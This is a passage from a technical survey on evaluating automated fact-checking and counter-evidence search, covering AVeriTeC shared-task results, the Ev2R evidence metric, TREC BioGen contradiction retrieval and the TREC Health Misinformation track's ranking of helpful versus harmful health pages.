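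One 2020 claim in AVeriTeC is that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The answers give total emissions of 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, followed by an estimated 3.4% rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018. The verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", a label that AVeriTeC adds to the usual three. The label also covers claims that are technically true but leave out important context. AVeriTeC doesn't guarantee that the evidence addresses the claimant's own reasons, but it records who made each claim, so a system can ask about the claimant.

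The date limit is only approximate. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the answers in their development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organization had checked the same claim earlier. Lu and Setiawan (2026) found in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* that 18.8% of the answers they could date reliably were newer than the claim. A model judged 84.4% of claims correctly when given all the evidence, and 78.2% when given only evidence known to predate the claim. They attribute 3.1 points of this difference to hindsight. The rest arises because removing every page without a usable date leaves little evidence.

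Later datasets added more safeguards. QuanTemp++, a dataset of numerical claims (*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, 2025), excludes more than 150 fact-checking domains and uses a search filter to remove pages published after the claim. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions and found that, for 41% of them, at least one page that passed the filter gave away the answer. Some pages had changed since their publication date, and others had newer headlines in a sidebar. In QuanTemp++, however, Lu and Setiawan found that only 4.1% of the evidence was newer than the claim, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

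### Results of the shared tasks

In competitions based on AVeriTeC, teams build systems to check the same claims. A correct verdict counts only if the system's evidence also matches the annotators' closely enough. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, and *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the second. The latest competition used AVerImaTeC, a related dataset of claims with images (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*).

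| Score | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' baseline | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| Winner, all claims | 63% | 33% | 55% |
| Winner, supported claims | 64% | 18% | 65% |
| Winner, refuted claims | 73% | 40% | 57% |
| Winner, not enough evidence | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| Winner, conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 19% | 6% | 29% |

Results from different years aren't comparable, because in 2025 the organizers changed how they scored evidence and required systems to use open models, run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. The 29% for conflicting evidence in 2026 is based on only about seven claims. In the 2024 competition, a date-format error leaked fact-checking articles into the documents supplied for some of the newer claims. This probably had little effect, since the winner scored 64% on the newer claims and 61% on the unaffected older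 ones.

Systems score low on "not enough evidence" every year. One reason is that most of the test claims are refuted, so several teams ignored the rarer labels. Ignoring them helps in a competition but would mislead a rater. In 2024, people read a sample of the evidence the systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. Where they judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had called the claim refuted 60% of the time and supported 12%. In 2025 the figures were 41% and 30%. Even the 2026 winner used a model that is now old, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may be better at recognizing when evidence is insufficient.

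### Ev2R: scoring evidence that differs from the reference

People can check the same claim with different evidence. For a claim comparing drinking in South Africa with other countries, one annotator might find that it ranked ninth of 53 African countries for alcohol consumption, and another that the average person drinks 7.1 liters. The 2024 competition compared evidence using METEOR, which relies largely on shared words and would give these two answers a low score. When two groups of annotators independently collected evidence for the same 100 claims, their average score was 0.22, below the 0.25 that the competition required. METEOR could also give a high score to evidence with contradictory numbers if the wording was similar. Its scores had almost no correlation (0.005) with people's ratings of how well the evidence covered the reference evidence.

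*Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) proposes a replacement in which a language model splits the retrieved evidence and the reference evidence into short factual statements and checks each set against the other.

precision = retrieved facts that the reference supports / all retrieved facts

recall = reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports / all reference facts

These combine into an F1 score. A separate classifier then reads the claim with the retrieved evidence and estimates the probability of the correct verdict. The final score gives the two parts equal weight:

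Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × probability of the correct verdict

The second part of the score gives credit to evidence that differs from the reference but supports the same verdict. One claim is that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by people living abroad. The reference evidence puts it seventh and the retrieved evidence sixth. Either ranking would refute the claim, but the two don't match. If F1 were 0 and the classifier gave "refuted" a probability of 0.9, Ev2R would be 0.45, whereas matching alone would give 0. The version using GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.50 with people's judgments of whether the retrieved evidence led to the same verdict as the reference, compared with −0.03 for METEOR as the competition used it.

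The competitions since 2025 have used only the recall formula, so a system that refutes a claim with different evidence can still score zero. The recall scores had a correlation with people's coverage ratings of about 0.40 in 2025 and 0.31 in 2026, compared with 0.50 between two human raters in 2026. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), a paper on that year's winning system, lists the entries' scores on both the old and new measures. By the old measure, the baseline would have come first with 0.50 and the winner fifth with 0.41.

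A counter-evidence search should be judged by how often it returns at least one passage that gives a rater good reason to doubt a false claim, not by whether it matches one reference.

### Calculating what an empty result is worth

Suppose a system checks 1,000 claims, of which 250 are false and 750 are true. On 5% of the true claims, the search raises a false alarm, which leaves 712.5 true claims with an empty result. If it finds counter-evidence for 10% of the false claims, the other 225 also have an empty result. The chance that a claim with an empty result is false is then

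225 / (225 + 712.5) = 24%

Before the search, the chance that a claim was false was 25%, or 250 claims in 1,000. If the chance is still close to 25% after an empty result, that result is almost no evidence that the claim is true. If the search finds counter-evidence for 80% of the false claims, only 50 of them have an empty result, along with an expected 712.5 of the 750 true claims. The chance that a claim with an empty result is false then falls to 50 / (50 + 712.5), or about 7%.

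| Share of false claims for which the search finds counter-evidence | False claims with an empty result | Chance that a claim with an empty result is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 237.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 225 | 24% |
| 30% | 175 | 20% |
| 45% | 137.5 | 16% |
| 80% | 50 | 7% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 2% |

In the first row, the search flags true and false claims equally often, so an empty result tells the rater nothing.

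In a small test on 20 AVeriTeC claims, searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for 6 of them (the 30% in the table). Adding questions written by a model raised this to 9 (45%), and using the annotators' own questions would have raised it to 16 (80%). The test counted evidence for any verdict and used models from 2023, so it is only a rough guide to how often a search today would find counter-evidence.

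Even a better search can't find a document that doesn't exist. If only 27% of false claims had evidence directly against them, as in Glockner and colleagues' sample, a search that found all of that evidence would still leave a 20% chance that a claim with an empty result was false. Rewording the search wouldn't lower that chance, so a system shouldn't treat several empty searches of the same corpus as independent confirmation of a claim.

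The chance that a claim is false after an empty result also depends on how many claims were false to begin with. If 60% were false, that chance would be 24% even with the search that catches 80% of false claims. That is no better than the nearly useless search did with the original claims.

A source's silence about something is stronger evidence when the source would be expected to mention it. El Lahib and colleagues give the example of a detailed CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran from 1951 to 2025. Because it mentions no war, a reader can reasonably infer that there wasn't one. The same reasoning can count against a claim. If vaccine production were killing sharks on a huge scale, credible sources would probably have reported it, so the lack of independent support is a reason to doubt the claim.

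### What to tell the rater

When a search finds nothing, the interface shouldn't display "verified", a green check mark or "no counter-evidence exists", particularly as raters may take silence as confirmation. It should describe the search and what an empty result is worth. For a medical claim, the message might read as follows, with invented figures:

> We searched medical abstracts published up to November 2026 and read 40 passages about this claim. None contradicted it. In tests, this search found counter-evidence for 3 in 10 false medical claims, so finding none here is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

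The figure in the third sentence has to come from a test on known false claims in the same field, with fact-checks and other leaked evidence removed. The test should also include true claims, to measure false alarms. If nobody has run such a test, the message should state that the search's ability to find counter-evidence is unknown.

The interface should use a different message when the search found no passages on the topic, since finding forty relevant passages that don't oppose a claim is more reassuring than finding none. It should also report any pages the system couldn't read. In the 2025 competition, the organizers collected an average of 1,019 web addresses per claim but extracted usable text from only 593. A system that can't read that many pages could easily miss counter-evidence.

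## Finding papers that contradict a biomedical answer

Most of the tests described so far score a system's verdict on a claim. In 2025 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included one that asked systems to find counter-evidence. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*. Systems were fairly good at finding additional papers that support a medical answer but very bad at finding papers that contradict it.

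### The task

In Task A of the BioGen track, a system receives a medical question, one sentence from an answer to it, and a list of papers already known to support that sentence. It must return up to three more papers that support the sentence and up to three that contradict it, chosen from 26,805,982 abstracts in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. According to the guidelines on the TREC website, contradicting papers matter more and should come first.

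The organizers took 40 questions and 194 answer sentences from the previous year's track, in which experts had curated the answers and checked the supporting papers. Some of these sentences are much easier to contradict than others. One, from an answer about lowering cortisol, recommends relaxation or "interacting with dogs for an hour". The next adds that melatonin and another hormone "might help as well", which is hard to refute because it is hedged. Another sentence describes cannabidiol as a non-psychoactive chemical found in cannabis, which is close to a definition.

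The organizers also built a baseline that runs a search and returns the three top-ranked new papers as support, without checking whether they are. It looks for contradictions by passing each retrieved paper to SciFive, an NLI model trained on medical text.

Seven teams entered. They came from GE HealthCare, the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics (SIB), Dalhousie and Concordia universities in Canada, and the University of Udine in Italy, plus two listed as InfoLab and Polito. Each could submit several versions of its system, called runs.

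### Results

Experts judged one run per team and the baseline on 10 of the 40 questions. They read 244 abstracts and labeled each as supporting, partially supporting, contradicting, neutral or irrelevant. Partial support counts under the relaxed standard but not the strict one, while contradictions have only one standard. Because the experts didn't read every paper the runs returned, the organizers used "soft recall", which gives a run full marks for a sentence if the run returned at least one correct paper.

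A language model, Llama 3.3, judged all the runs on all 194 sentences. The table shows both sets of scores, in percent, for the eight runs that the experts judged.

| Team | Support precision, relaxed (experts) | Contradiction precision (experts) | Contradiction recall (experts) | Support F1 (model) | Contradiction F1 (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 44.3 | 4.7 |
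| InfoLab | 61.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 54.5 | 11.9 |
| GE HealthCare | 68.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 53.5 | 8.6 |
| Dalhousie | 30.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 48.8 | 0.3 |
| Udine | 40.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 39.1 | 1.9 |
| Concordia | 68.3 | 0 | 0 | 64.1 | 4.8 |
| Polito | 61.7 | 0 | 0 | 55.8 | 4.8 |
| SIB | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 58.9 | 0 |

Across all runs, the model judge gave its highest support score, 67.7, to another Concordia run and its highest contradiction score, 15.7, to another InfoLab run. In the experts' judgment, no run beat the baseline at finding contradictions.

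The support scores are less impressive than they look. Experts found that 55% of the papers the baseline offered as support gave at least partial support, although the baseline had only picked the top search results. When a sentence is true and well studied, most papers on its topic will agree with it. Under the strict standard, the highest support precision was 41.7%. The model judge seems to apply a standard closer to the relaxed one. It put the Udine run's support precision at 41%, while the experts put it at 40% under the relaxed standard and 15% under the strict one.

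### How much the scores can tell us

The experts' ranking of the runs on contradictions is based on very little data. They scored each question separately and averaged over ten questions, so a run could reach 10% recall by succeeding on every sentence of one question and failing on the other nine. The baseline leads InfoLab and GE HealthCare in recall by 3.3 percentage points, a third of what one question can contribute, and that difference could come from a single sentence.

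The choice of papers for the experts to read may also have hurt systems that found papers the others missed. The organizers favored papers that several runs had returned, while making sure that every run and every sentence had at least one paper read. A contradicting paper that only one system found was less likely to be read, and a better search should find more papers like that.

Both kinds of judging appear to give a zero when a system returns no contradicting papers. The SIB run in the table never looked for contradicting papers, and it received a precision of 0% instead of no score. In the automatic results, the lowest contradiction precision above zero is 0.52%, which is 1 divided by 194, so the average seems to include every sentence, whether or not anything contradicts it. A system that correctly returns nothing for a sentence gets the same zero as one that returns three irrelevant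 papers. This encourages teams to guess, although a rater would much prefer the system that returns nothing.

It also means that a perfect system wouldn't score 100%. Nobody knows how many of the 194 sentences have a contradicting paper in PubMed. If only 50 do, the highest possible F1 is about 26, and InfoLab's 15.7 is 61% of the maximum. If 100 do, the maximum is about 52, and InfoLab reached 30% of it. If we trust the model judge, at least 38 do, because InfoLab's best run had to find contradicting papers for that many sentences to reach its contradiction recall of 19.4%.

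Recall in the automatic results most likely covers only the papers that a run itself returned, so it measures whether the run correctly labeled them as supporting or contradicting. The SIB run has a support recall of 74.23%, which is exactly 144 of the 194 sentences, as if each sentence had scored either one or zero. Three papers per sentence can't be all the supporting papers in PubMed for that many sentences. If recall does cover only returned papers, it doesn't account for the contradicting papers that a run missed.

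The model judge may miss contradictions that experts recognize. Gupta and colleagues leave a detailed comparison with the experts to future work, but they report results from both for the track's other task, Task B. In that task, systems wrote their own answers and cited up to three papers in support of each sentence. Experts and Llama 3.3 both checked whether any of the cited papers contradicted the sentence instead. In 15 of the 17 runs that both scored, the experts found more contradictions than the model did. The median rate was 3.2% of citations according to the experts and 0.8% according to the model.

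Llama 3.3 therefore probably misses some contradictions that experts notice, which would make the automatic scores in Task A too low. But it can also count too many contradictions. It counted some for Concordia's and Polito's runs, while the experts, who read fewer papers, counted none.

In the worst Task B run, 6.5% of the papers cited as support contradicted the sentence they were attached to. Checking the stance of the papers an answer already cites takes much less work than searching PubMed, and it would sometimes give raters counter-evidence.

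### How GE HealthCare's system works

*Negation is Not Semantic* describes the system that came second among the teams in the model's contradiction scores. It handles support and contradiction separately. For support, it takes the top 100 results of a BM25 search, and a cross-encoder trained on 255 million clicks from PubMed searches picks the best three. The search for contradictions goes deeper:

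1. BM25 searches PubMed with the question and the answer sentence joined together, and the system keeps the top 1,000 abstracts.
2. The system splits each abstract into sentences and keeps those that match one of 23 negation patterns, such as "did not" or "no effect". According to NIST's *Runs*, it falls back on the first few sentences if nothing matches.
3. A small NLI model compares each remaining sentence with the answer sentence and writes out a label.
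4. If the model labels at least one sentence in an abstract "contradiction", the abstract becomes a candidate.
5. The system returns the first three candidates in BM25 order.

The search goes to a depth of 1,000 so that it can include rare contradicting papers, and the negation filter is meant to remove most of the agreeing ones. For the claim that vitamin D prevents fractures, a sentence reporting that vitamin D "did not" lower the risk would pass the filter. But a sentence reporting that people who took vitamin D had more fractures contains no negation, so the filter would normally remove it.

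The last two steps are a weak point. If the NLI model wrongly flags just 1% of the 1,000 abstracts, that adds ten false alarms to the candidates for three places, which go to the flagged abstracts that share the most words with the answer. This ranking ignores how strongly a paper contradicts the sentence and how good its evidence is, so a small laboratory study could displace a large trial.

The track supplied no examples of contradicting papers, so GE HealthCare's team chose this design by testing five versions on SciFact, the dataset of scientific claims described earlier. They used 188 claims, of which 124 had a supporting abstract and 64 a contradicting one. The score was mean reciprocal rank, which gives a claim 1 if the first correct abstract is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, then averages over the claims.

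| Version | Support | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 without a negation filter | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 combined with dense retrieval | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| 25 negated queries, dense retrieval and a scoring formula | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense retrieval with the negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 with the negation filter (used in the track) | 0.810 | 0.750 |

Classifying single sentences was essential. When the NLI model read whole abstracts, the final version's contradiction score was only 0.156.

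The version with negated queries did worst, which seems to count against disconfirming queries. It turned each claim into 25 searches with templates such as "no effect of" and "fails to show". *Negation is Not Semantic* attributes this result partly to dense retrieval's trouble with negation. I doubt that this is the main reason, because the dense version with the negation filter had the highest contradiction score of all five versions. It beat BM25 by only about one claim in 64, so the choice of retriever hardly mattered for contradictions on this test.

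The scoring formula is a more likely cause. It ranked each abstract by

score = P(contradiction) − 0.5 × P(entailment) + 0.1 × (number of negation cues, up to 6) / 6

and took both probabilities as the average of two comparisons, from abstract to claim and from claim to abstract. The paper works through a claim that a protein called ALDH1 goes with better outcomes in breast cancer, and an abstract that links it to a poor prognosis. Going from abstract to claim, the NLI model gave contradiction a probability of 0.99. In the other direction it gave entailment a probability of 1.00, which is simply wrong. The averages were both 0.50, and with one negation cue the score was 0.50 − 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27. Using only the first comparison, the abstract would have scored 1.00. The experiment changed the queries and the scoring together, so it can't show whether negated queries help.

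### From 0.750 on SciFact to 8.6 in the track

The contradiction score was 0.750 out of 1 with SciFact and 8.6 out of 100 with PubMed, but the two aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The SciFact score is an average over 64 claims that each have a known contradicting abstract. The PubMed score is an F1 averaged over 194 sentences, an unknown number of which have no contradicting abstract. The system's automatic recall on PubMed was 14.0%, so the model judge must have accepted at least one of the system's contradicting papers for at least 28 of those sentences.

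Even so, much of the gap is probably real. SciFact's corpus has 5,183 abstracts, so retrieving the top 1,000 covers 19% of it. In PubMed, the top 1,000 covers about 0.004%, and the system would have to classify more than five million abstracts per sentence to reach 19%. Almost any retriever will get the contradicting abstract into the top 1,000 on SciFact, so SciFact mostly tests classification and ranking, whereas a PubMed search may never retrieve the contradicting paper for the system to classify.

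The claims also differ. SciFact's refuted claims are negated findings, so the abstract containing the original finding contradicts them directly. The track's sentences come from answers that experts curated, so most of them are probably true. A paper that contradicts a true sentence tends to be an outlier, an older result or a study of unusual patients, and may well disagree with only part of the sentence. The NLI model was also trained on hospital notes, which read quite differently from research abstracts.

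Comparing two designs on SciFact can still show which one fails, as it did for reading whole abstracts, but it can't show how well the other will work on PubMed.

### What the other teams tried

Two teams searched more directly for contradicting papers. In *Dal@TREC25*, Arora, Jaiswal and colleagues at Dalhousie had one model write a query for evidence against each sentence and another classify the 30 closest papers. For a sentence about bone and dental problems caused by mutations in the gene RUNX2, the query began with the claim that research shows "no direct association with skeletal malformations". The association is well established, so there may be no paper that contradicts it. The team's two runs, which differed only in their prompts, scored 1.2 and 0.3 for contradiction. One prompt included emotional appeals, such as telling the model that the task was important to the writer's career.

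The SIB team split each sentence into separate claims, negated each claim, and asked a model which papers confirmed the negation. For example, "sleep apnea can be prevented by losing weight" became "sleep apnea cannot be prevented by losing weight". The two runs that used this method scored about 2.2, while an earlier SIB run that only classified the results of a keyword search scored 4.2. Mottin, Mottaz and colleagues, in *SIB Text-Mining group at TREC BioGen 2025*, suspect that the problem was retrieval. A paper can contradict "X is due to Y" by showing that X is due to Z, and a search for text similar to the claim or its negation may not find that paper.

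Concordia's team instead searched with the question, hoping that a neutral query would return papers on both sides. As Gurushankar Saisudha and Bergler explain in *Multi-System Biomedical QA with Post-Hoc Sentence Attribution for TREC BioGen*, one of their two runs filtered the results with an NLI model before a language model chose the contradicting papers. The filter made no real difference, as the run with it scored 4.6 and the other scored 4.8. Polito fine-tuned a classifier of the same type as the baseline's, using almost 43,000 examples, about 10,000 of them contradictions. It also scored 4.8, which was 0.1 points above the baseline.

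Udine compared retrievers while keeping the classifier the same. Lunardi, Zamolo and colleagues, in *TREC BioGen 2025*, report that BM25 was much better than dense retrieval for support (F1 of 39.1 against 19.8) but slightly worse for contradiction (1.9 against 5.1). This fits the earlier experiment with edited documents, in which BM25 tended to rank the contradicting version lower. However, the difference for contradiction amounts to only about six sentences, and reranking reduced the dense score to 3.8.

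None of these comparisons is strong enough to settle how to search. The teams that described how they decided whether a paper contradicted a sentence used small models, such as Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, that are now far behind the best. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes at that step. They could also read many more abstracts per sentence, which would cost more but make the results depend less on the first search.

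InfoLab's method would be the most useful one to know, since its four best runs took the top four places for contradiction, but the team hasn't described it. In NIST's list, where other teams describe their methods, InfoLab's Task A entries contain only a punctuation mark, and NIST's *Proceedings* (2025) include no paper from the team. Its fifth run scored 0.5, so whatever worked in the other four was not common to all five.

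In January 2026 the track's website still described only the 2025 edition. NIST's *2025 BioGen Track* (2026) provides the sentences, which can still be used to test newer systems, and names the program that produced the automatic scores, but it lists no expert judgments. Anyone who wants better evidence than the model judge can give will have to pay experts to read the papers, and should ask them to record the sentences for which no one could find a contradicting paper.

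## Ranking helpful health pages above harmful ones

The BioGen systems found few PubMed papers that contradict a curated medical answer, but pages that contradict correct medical advice are much easier to find on the open web. A counter-evidence search that returns these pages could leave a rater worse informed, so some researchers in health search rank pages by correctness as well as relevance.

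### How incorrect search results affect people's decisions

Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, asked 60 university students to decide whether each of ten treatments, such as cinnamon for diabetes, helps, does not help, or has inconclusive evidence. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane Reviews, which are systematic reviews of clinical evidence, and chose five treatments that work and five that don't. "Inconclusive" was therefore always wrong, but they counted a decision as harmful only if it was the opposite of the truth.

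Each student answered two of the questions without any search results. For the other eight, they saw what looked like a search engine page, with ten results they could open. Either eight of the results were correct and two incorrect, or the reverse. The highest-ranked correct result was in either first or third place.

| Search results | Place of first correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
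|---|---|---|---|
| Eight incorrect, two correct | Third | 23% | 41% |
| Eight incorrect, two correct | First | 23% | 35% |
| None | – | 43% | 20% |
| Eight correct, two incorrect | Third | 59% | 13% |
| Eight correct, two incorrect | First | 70% | 6% |

Students did worse with mostly incorrect results than with no results, and worse than the 33% that random guessing would give. With mostly incorrect results, students who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Real search results can be this lopsided. Pogacar and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results for treatment queries said the treatment helped, and only 7% said it did not.

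The mostly incorrect lists resemble the evidence for a false claim with two good opposing pages added but not labeled. Even with those two pages, students were less accurate than they were without searching. The experiment can't show how much the two pages helped, because no list was entirely incorrect.

The mostly correct lists resemble a true claim with two misleading pages added. With these lists, students made harmful decisions 13% of the time when the misleading pages came first and 6% when a correct page came first. Across all the lists, the effect of order on harmful decisions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

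Students were also reluctant to conclude that a treatment doesn't work. With search results, they were right about 55% of the time for effective treatments and 33% for ineffective ones. Some of that gap may come from the pages in those results. For some ineffective treatments, the researchers couldn't find eight pages stating that the treatment doesn't help, so they used pages about its side effects, which don't address whether it works.

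*Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions* (Abualsaud and Smucker, 2019) reanalyzed the students' clicks. Students who spent more of their time on correct information made fewer harmful decisions, and the last page a student opened seemed to affect the decision more than the first.

| Search results | First page opened: correct → incorrect | Last page opened: correct → incorrect |
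|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 71% → 62% | 70% → 55% |
| Mostly incorrect | 29% → 21% | 41% → 18% |

The figures are the share of correct decisions. If the last page has this effect, showing counter-evidence after the model's quotation would give the counter-evidence extra weight, which is useful when the claim is false and harmful when it is true. But students chose which pages to open and when to stop, so a student who already believed cinnamon worked might have stopped as soon as a page agreed. Abualsaud and Smucker couldn't rule this out because nobody had asked the students beforehand what they believed.

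### The Health Misinformation track

TREC, the series of shared tests that later included BioGen, ran a track on this problem from 2019 to 2022, called the Decision Track in its first year and the Health Misinformation Track after that. The track treated incorrect information as harmful and asked participants not to return it, whereas most search tests treat a wrong page as merely irrelevant, like a page on another subject.

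*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, 2021) describes the track's third edition, which used a collection of more than a billion web pages. Each of the 50 topics was a question about whether a treatment works, and the organizers based the correct answer on a source they considered credible. One topic was "Should I apply ice to a burn?", and the correct answer was no.

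Judges assessed each page's usefulness, its credibility, and whether it supported or discouraged the treatment. They were told not to look at the official answer while judging. The organizers then compared each page's stance with that answer. A page is correct if it supports a treatment that works or discourages one that doesn't, and incorrect if it does the opposite. They combined the judgments into a grade:

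| Type of page | Grade |
|---|---|
| Useful and correct | 7 to 12, rising with credibility and then usefulness |
| Useful, but takes no side | 1 to 6, rising in the same way |
| Not useful | 0 |
| Useful in topic, but incorrect | −1 for low credibility, −2 for good, −3 for excellent |

Pages with positive grades count as helpful and those with negative grades as harmful. An incorrect page from an excellent source gets the worst grade, presumably because readers are most likely to believe it. In 2021 the judges had time for only 35 topics and found harmful pages for 32 of them. In 2022 they found harmful pages for 37 of 45 topics, as Clarke, Maistro and colleagues (2022) report in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*.

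The official answers to the 2021 and 2022 topics could only be yes or no, even for a treatment that works for some people and not others. If a topic asked whether vitamin D prevents fractures and the official answer was no, a page about the benefits for deficient nursing-home residents could count as harmful. The answers were also based on different kinds of evidence. Some cited a Cochrane Review, but for "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?", the organizers linked to a page on the manufacturer's website, though the answer is surely right.

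### Compatibility: comparing a ranking with an ideal one

The track scored each ranking by its compatibility with two ideal lists. One contains the helpful pages with the best first, and the other contains the harmful pages with the worst first. The measure is based on rank-biased overlap, which compares the top of two lists at every depth and gives more weight to the first few places:

compatibility = (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …) / (1 + p + p² + …)

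Here A₁ is 1 if both lists have the same page in first place and 0 otherwise. A₂ is the share of the top two pages that the lists have in common, A₃ is the share of the top three, and so on. The number p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight falls. If several pages have the same grade, the ideal list puts them in whichever order best matches the system's ranking.

Suppose the ideal helpful list for the burn question is H1, H2, H3, and the ideal harmful list is X1, X2, X3. A search returns X1, H1, H2, so the first result is a page that recommends ice. With p = 0.5 and three places, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75.

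- Compatibility with the helpful list is (0 + 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 2/3) / 1.75 = 0.24.
- Compatibility with the harmful list is (1 + 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/3) / 1.75 = 0.76.

The helpful score minus the harmful score is −0.52. If the system moved X1 to the bottom and returned H1, H2, X1, the helpful score would be 0.95 and the harmful score 0.05, for a difference of 0.90. The same three pages can therefore score very well or very badly, depending on their order. Real evaluations use longer lists and a p closer to 1, so the order of the first few results matters less than in this example.

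### Better relevance ranking also promotes harmful pages

The table shows some of the 2021 results, with differences calculated before rounding.

| System | Had the correct answer? | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | No | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |
| BM25 on a collection chosen for credibility | No | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| BM25 with a neural reranker | No | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
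| People searching for correct pages | Yes | 0.264 | 0.055 | 0.208 |
| Vera | Yes | 0.297 | 0.038 | 0.259 |

BM25's ranking was slightly closer to the harmful list than to the helpful one. The neural reranker was much better at finding helpful pages, but it also moved harmful ones up. *Vera* (2021) reports the same problem in rankers trained on MS MARCO, the collection of web queries. Its passages are mostly credible, so training on it does little to teach a ranker to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

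Restricting the search to more credible pages improved both scores without requiring the answer. But the effect on harmful pages was fairly small, and only systems that had the answer achieved much larger improvements.

### How Vera uses a predicted answer

Vera reranks pages by their stance toward the correct answer. In its original form it needs someone to supply that answer, as *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) points out. In 2022 the track withheld the answers, so systems had to predict them. Pradeep and Lin (2024), in *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, describe an automated version:

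1. A language model predicts whether the answer to the question is yes or no.
2. A language model rewrites the question as a statement of that answer, such as "Wearing ankle brace does not help heal achilles tendonitis".
3. BM25 retrieves 1,000 pages, and a cross-encoder called monoT5 scores their relevance to the statement.
4. Vera estimates the probabilities that each page answers the question with yes (t) or no (f).
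5. The system combines the relevance score s with the stance.

The final score depends on the predicted answer:

score = λ × s + (1 − λ) × (t − f) if the prediction is yes

score = λ × s + (1 − λ) × (f − t) if the prediction is no

The weight λ sets how much relevance counts toward a page's score. In an invented example with λ = 0.5, one page recommends ice for burns (s = 0.9, t = 0.90, f = 0.05) and a second warns against it (s = 0.8, t = 0.05, f = 0.90). If the system correctly predicts "no", the first page scores 0.45 − 0.425 = 0.025 and the second scores 0.40 + 0.425 = 0.825. If it wrongly predicts "yes", the first scores 0.875 and the second scores −0.025.

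Pradeep and Lin tested different sources for the predicted answer on the 2022 topics:

| Ranking method | Source of the answer | Answers correct | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | None | – | 0.193 | 0.149 | 0.044 |
| BM25 and monoT5 | None | – | 0.284 | 0.194 | 0.090 |
| The same, with the rewritten question | GPT-3 | 86% | 0.328 | 0.126 | 0.201 |
| The same, with Vera | GPT-3 | 86% | 0.339 | 0.117 | 0.222 |
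| The same, with Vera | GPT-3 and the retrieved pages | 88% | 0.346 | 0.089 | 0.257 |
| The same, with Vera | GPT-4 | 94% | 0.353 | 0.089 | 0.264 |
| The same, with Vera | Official answers | 100% | 0.360 | 0.080 | 0.281 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary reranking came from adding the predicted answer to the query, and Vera's stance scores added less. This need not conflict with the weak results for negated queries described earlier, because monoT5 is a cross-encoder, and cross-encoders handle negation better than bi-encoders do.

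The GPT models answered from their training, with eight worked examples in the prompt but no retrieved pages. Pradeep and Lin also tried predicting the answer from the pages alone, by averaging Vera's scores for the top 50. That method was right only 68% of the time and answered "yes" to 48% of the questions whose correct answer was no. The number of web pages that favor a treatment depends partly on how many people promote it.

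Such a count is tempting because it needs no outside knowledge. Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022), in *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021*, explain that claim-checking models assume their source is correct, so a health search needs another step to decide which side is right. They decided by majority vote among the retrieved pages. Combined with their relevance and credibility models, the vote produced one of the best automatic results of 2021, with a difference of 0.042. They didn't report how often the vote chose the right side.

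### When the predicted answer is wrong

The team behind Vera also entered versions in 2022 that apparently reversed GPT-3's answers, since their names contain "neg" and their predictions were right 14% of the time instead of 86%. With GPT-3's own answers, one version scored 0.341 for helpful pages and 0.117 for harmful ones. With the reversed answers, the scores were 0.148 and 0.287. BM25 alone scored 0.199 and 0.149, so ranking by a wrong answer was much worse than not predicting an answer.

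These averages understate the damage from a single wrong prediction, because each version still got some answers right. Treating each score as a mix of right and wrong predictions gives estimates of roughly 0.38 helpful and 0.08 harmful when the prediction is right, and 0.11 helpful and 0.32 harmful when it is wrong. The estimates for right predictions are close to what Pradeep and Lin measured with the official answers.

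Average accuracy is even less reassuring when the system is used to check a model's own answers. If a wrong answer reflects an error in what the model learned, the same model will probably predict that answer again when it guides the search. The system will then rank pages that repeat the mistake above pages that could correct it. A model with 94% accuracy could still fail on most of the claims for which a rater needs counter-evidence. Using a different model to predict the answer would help only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

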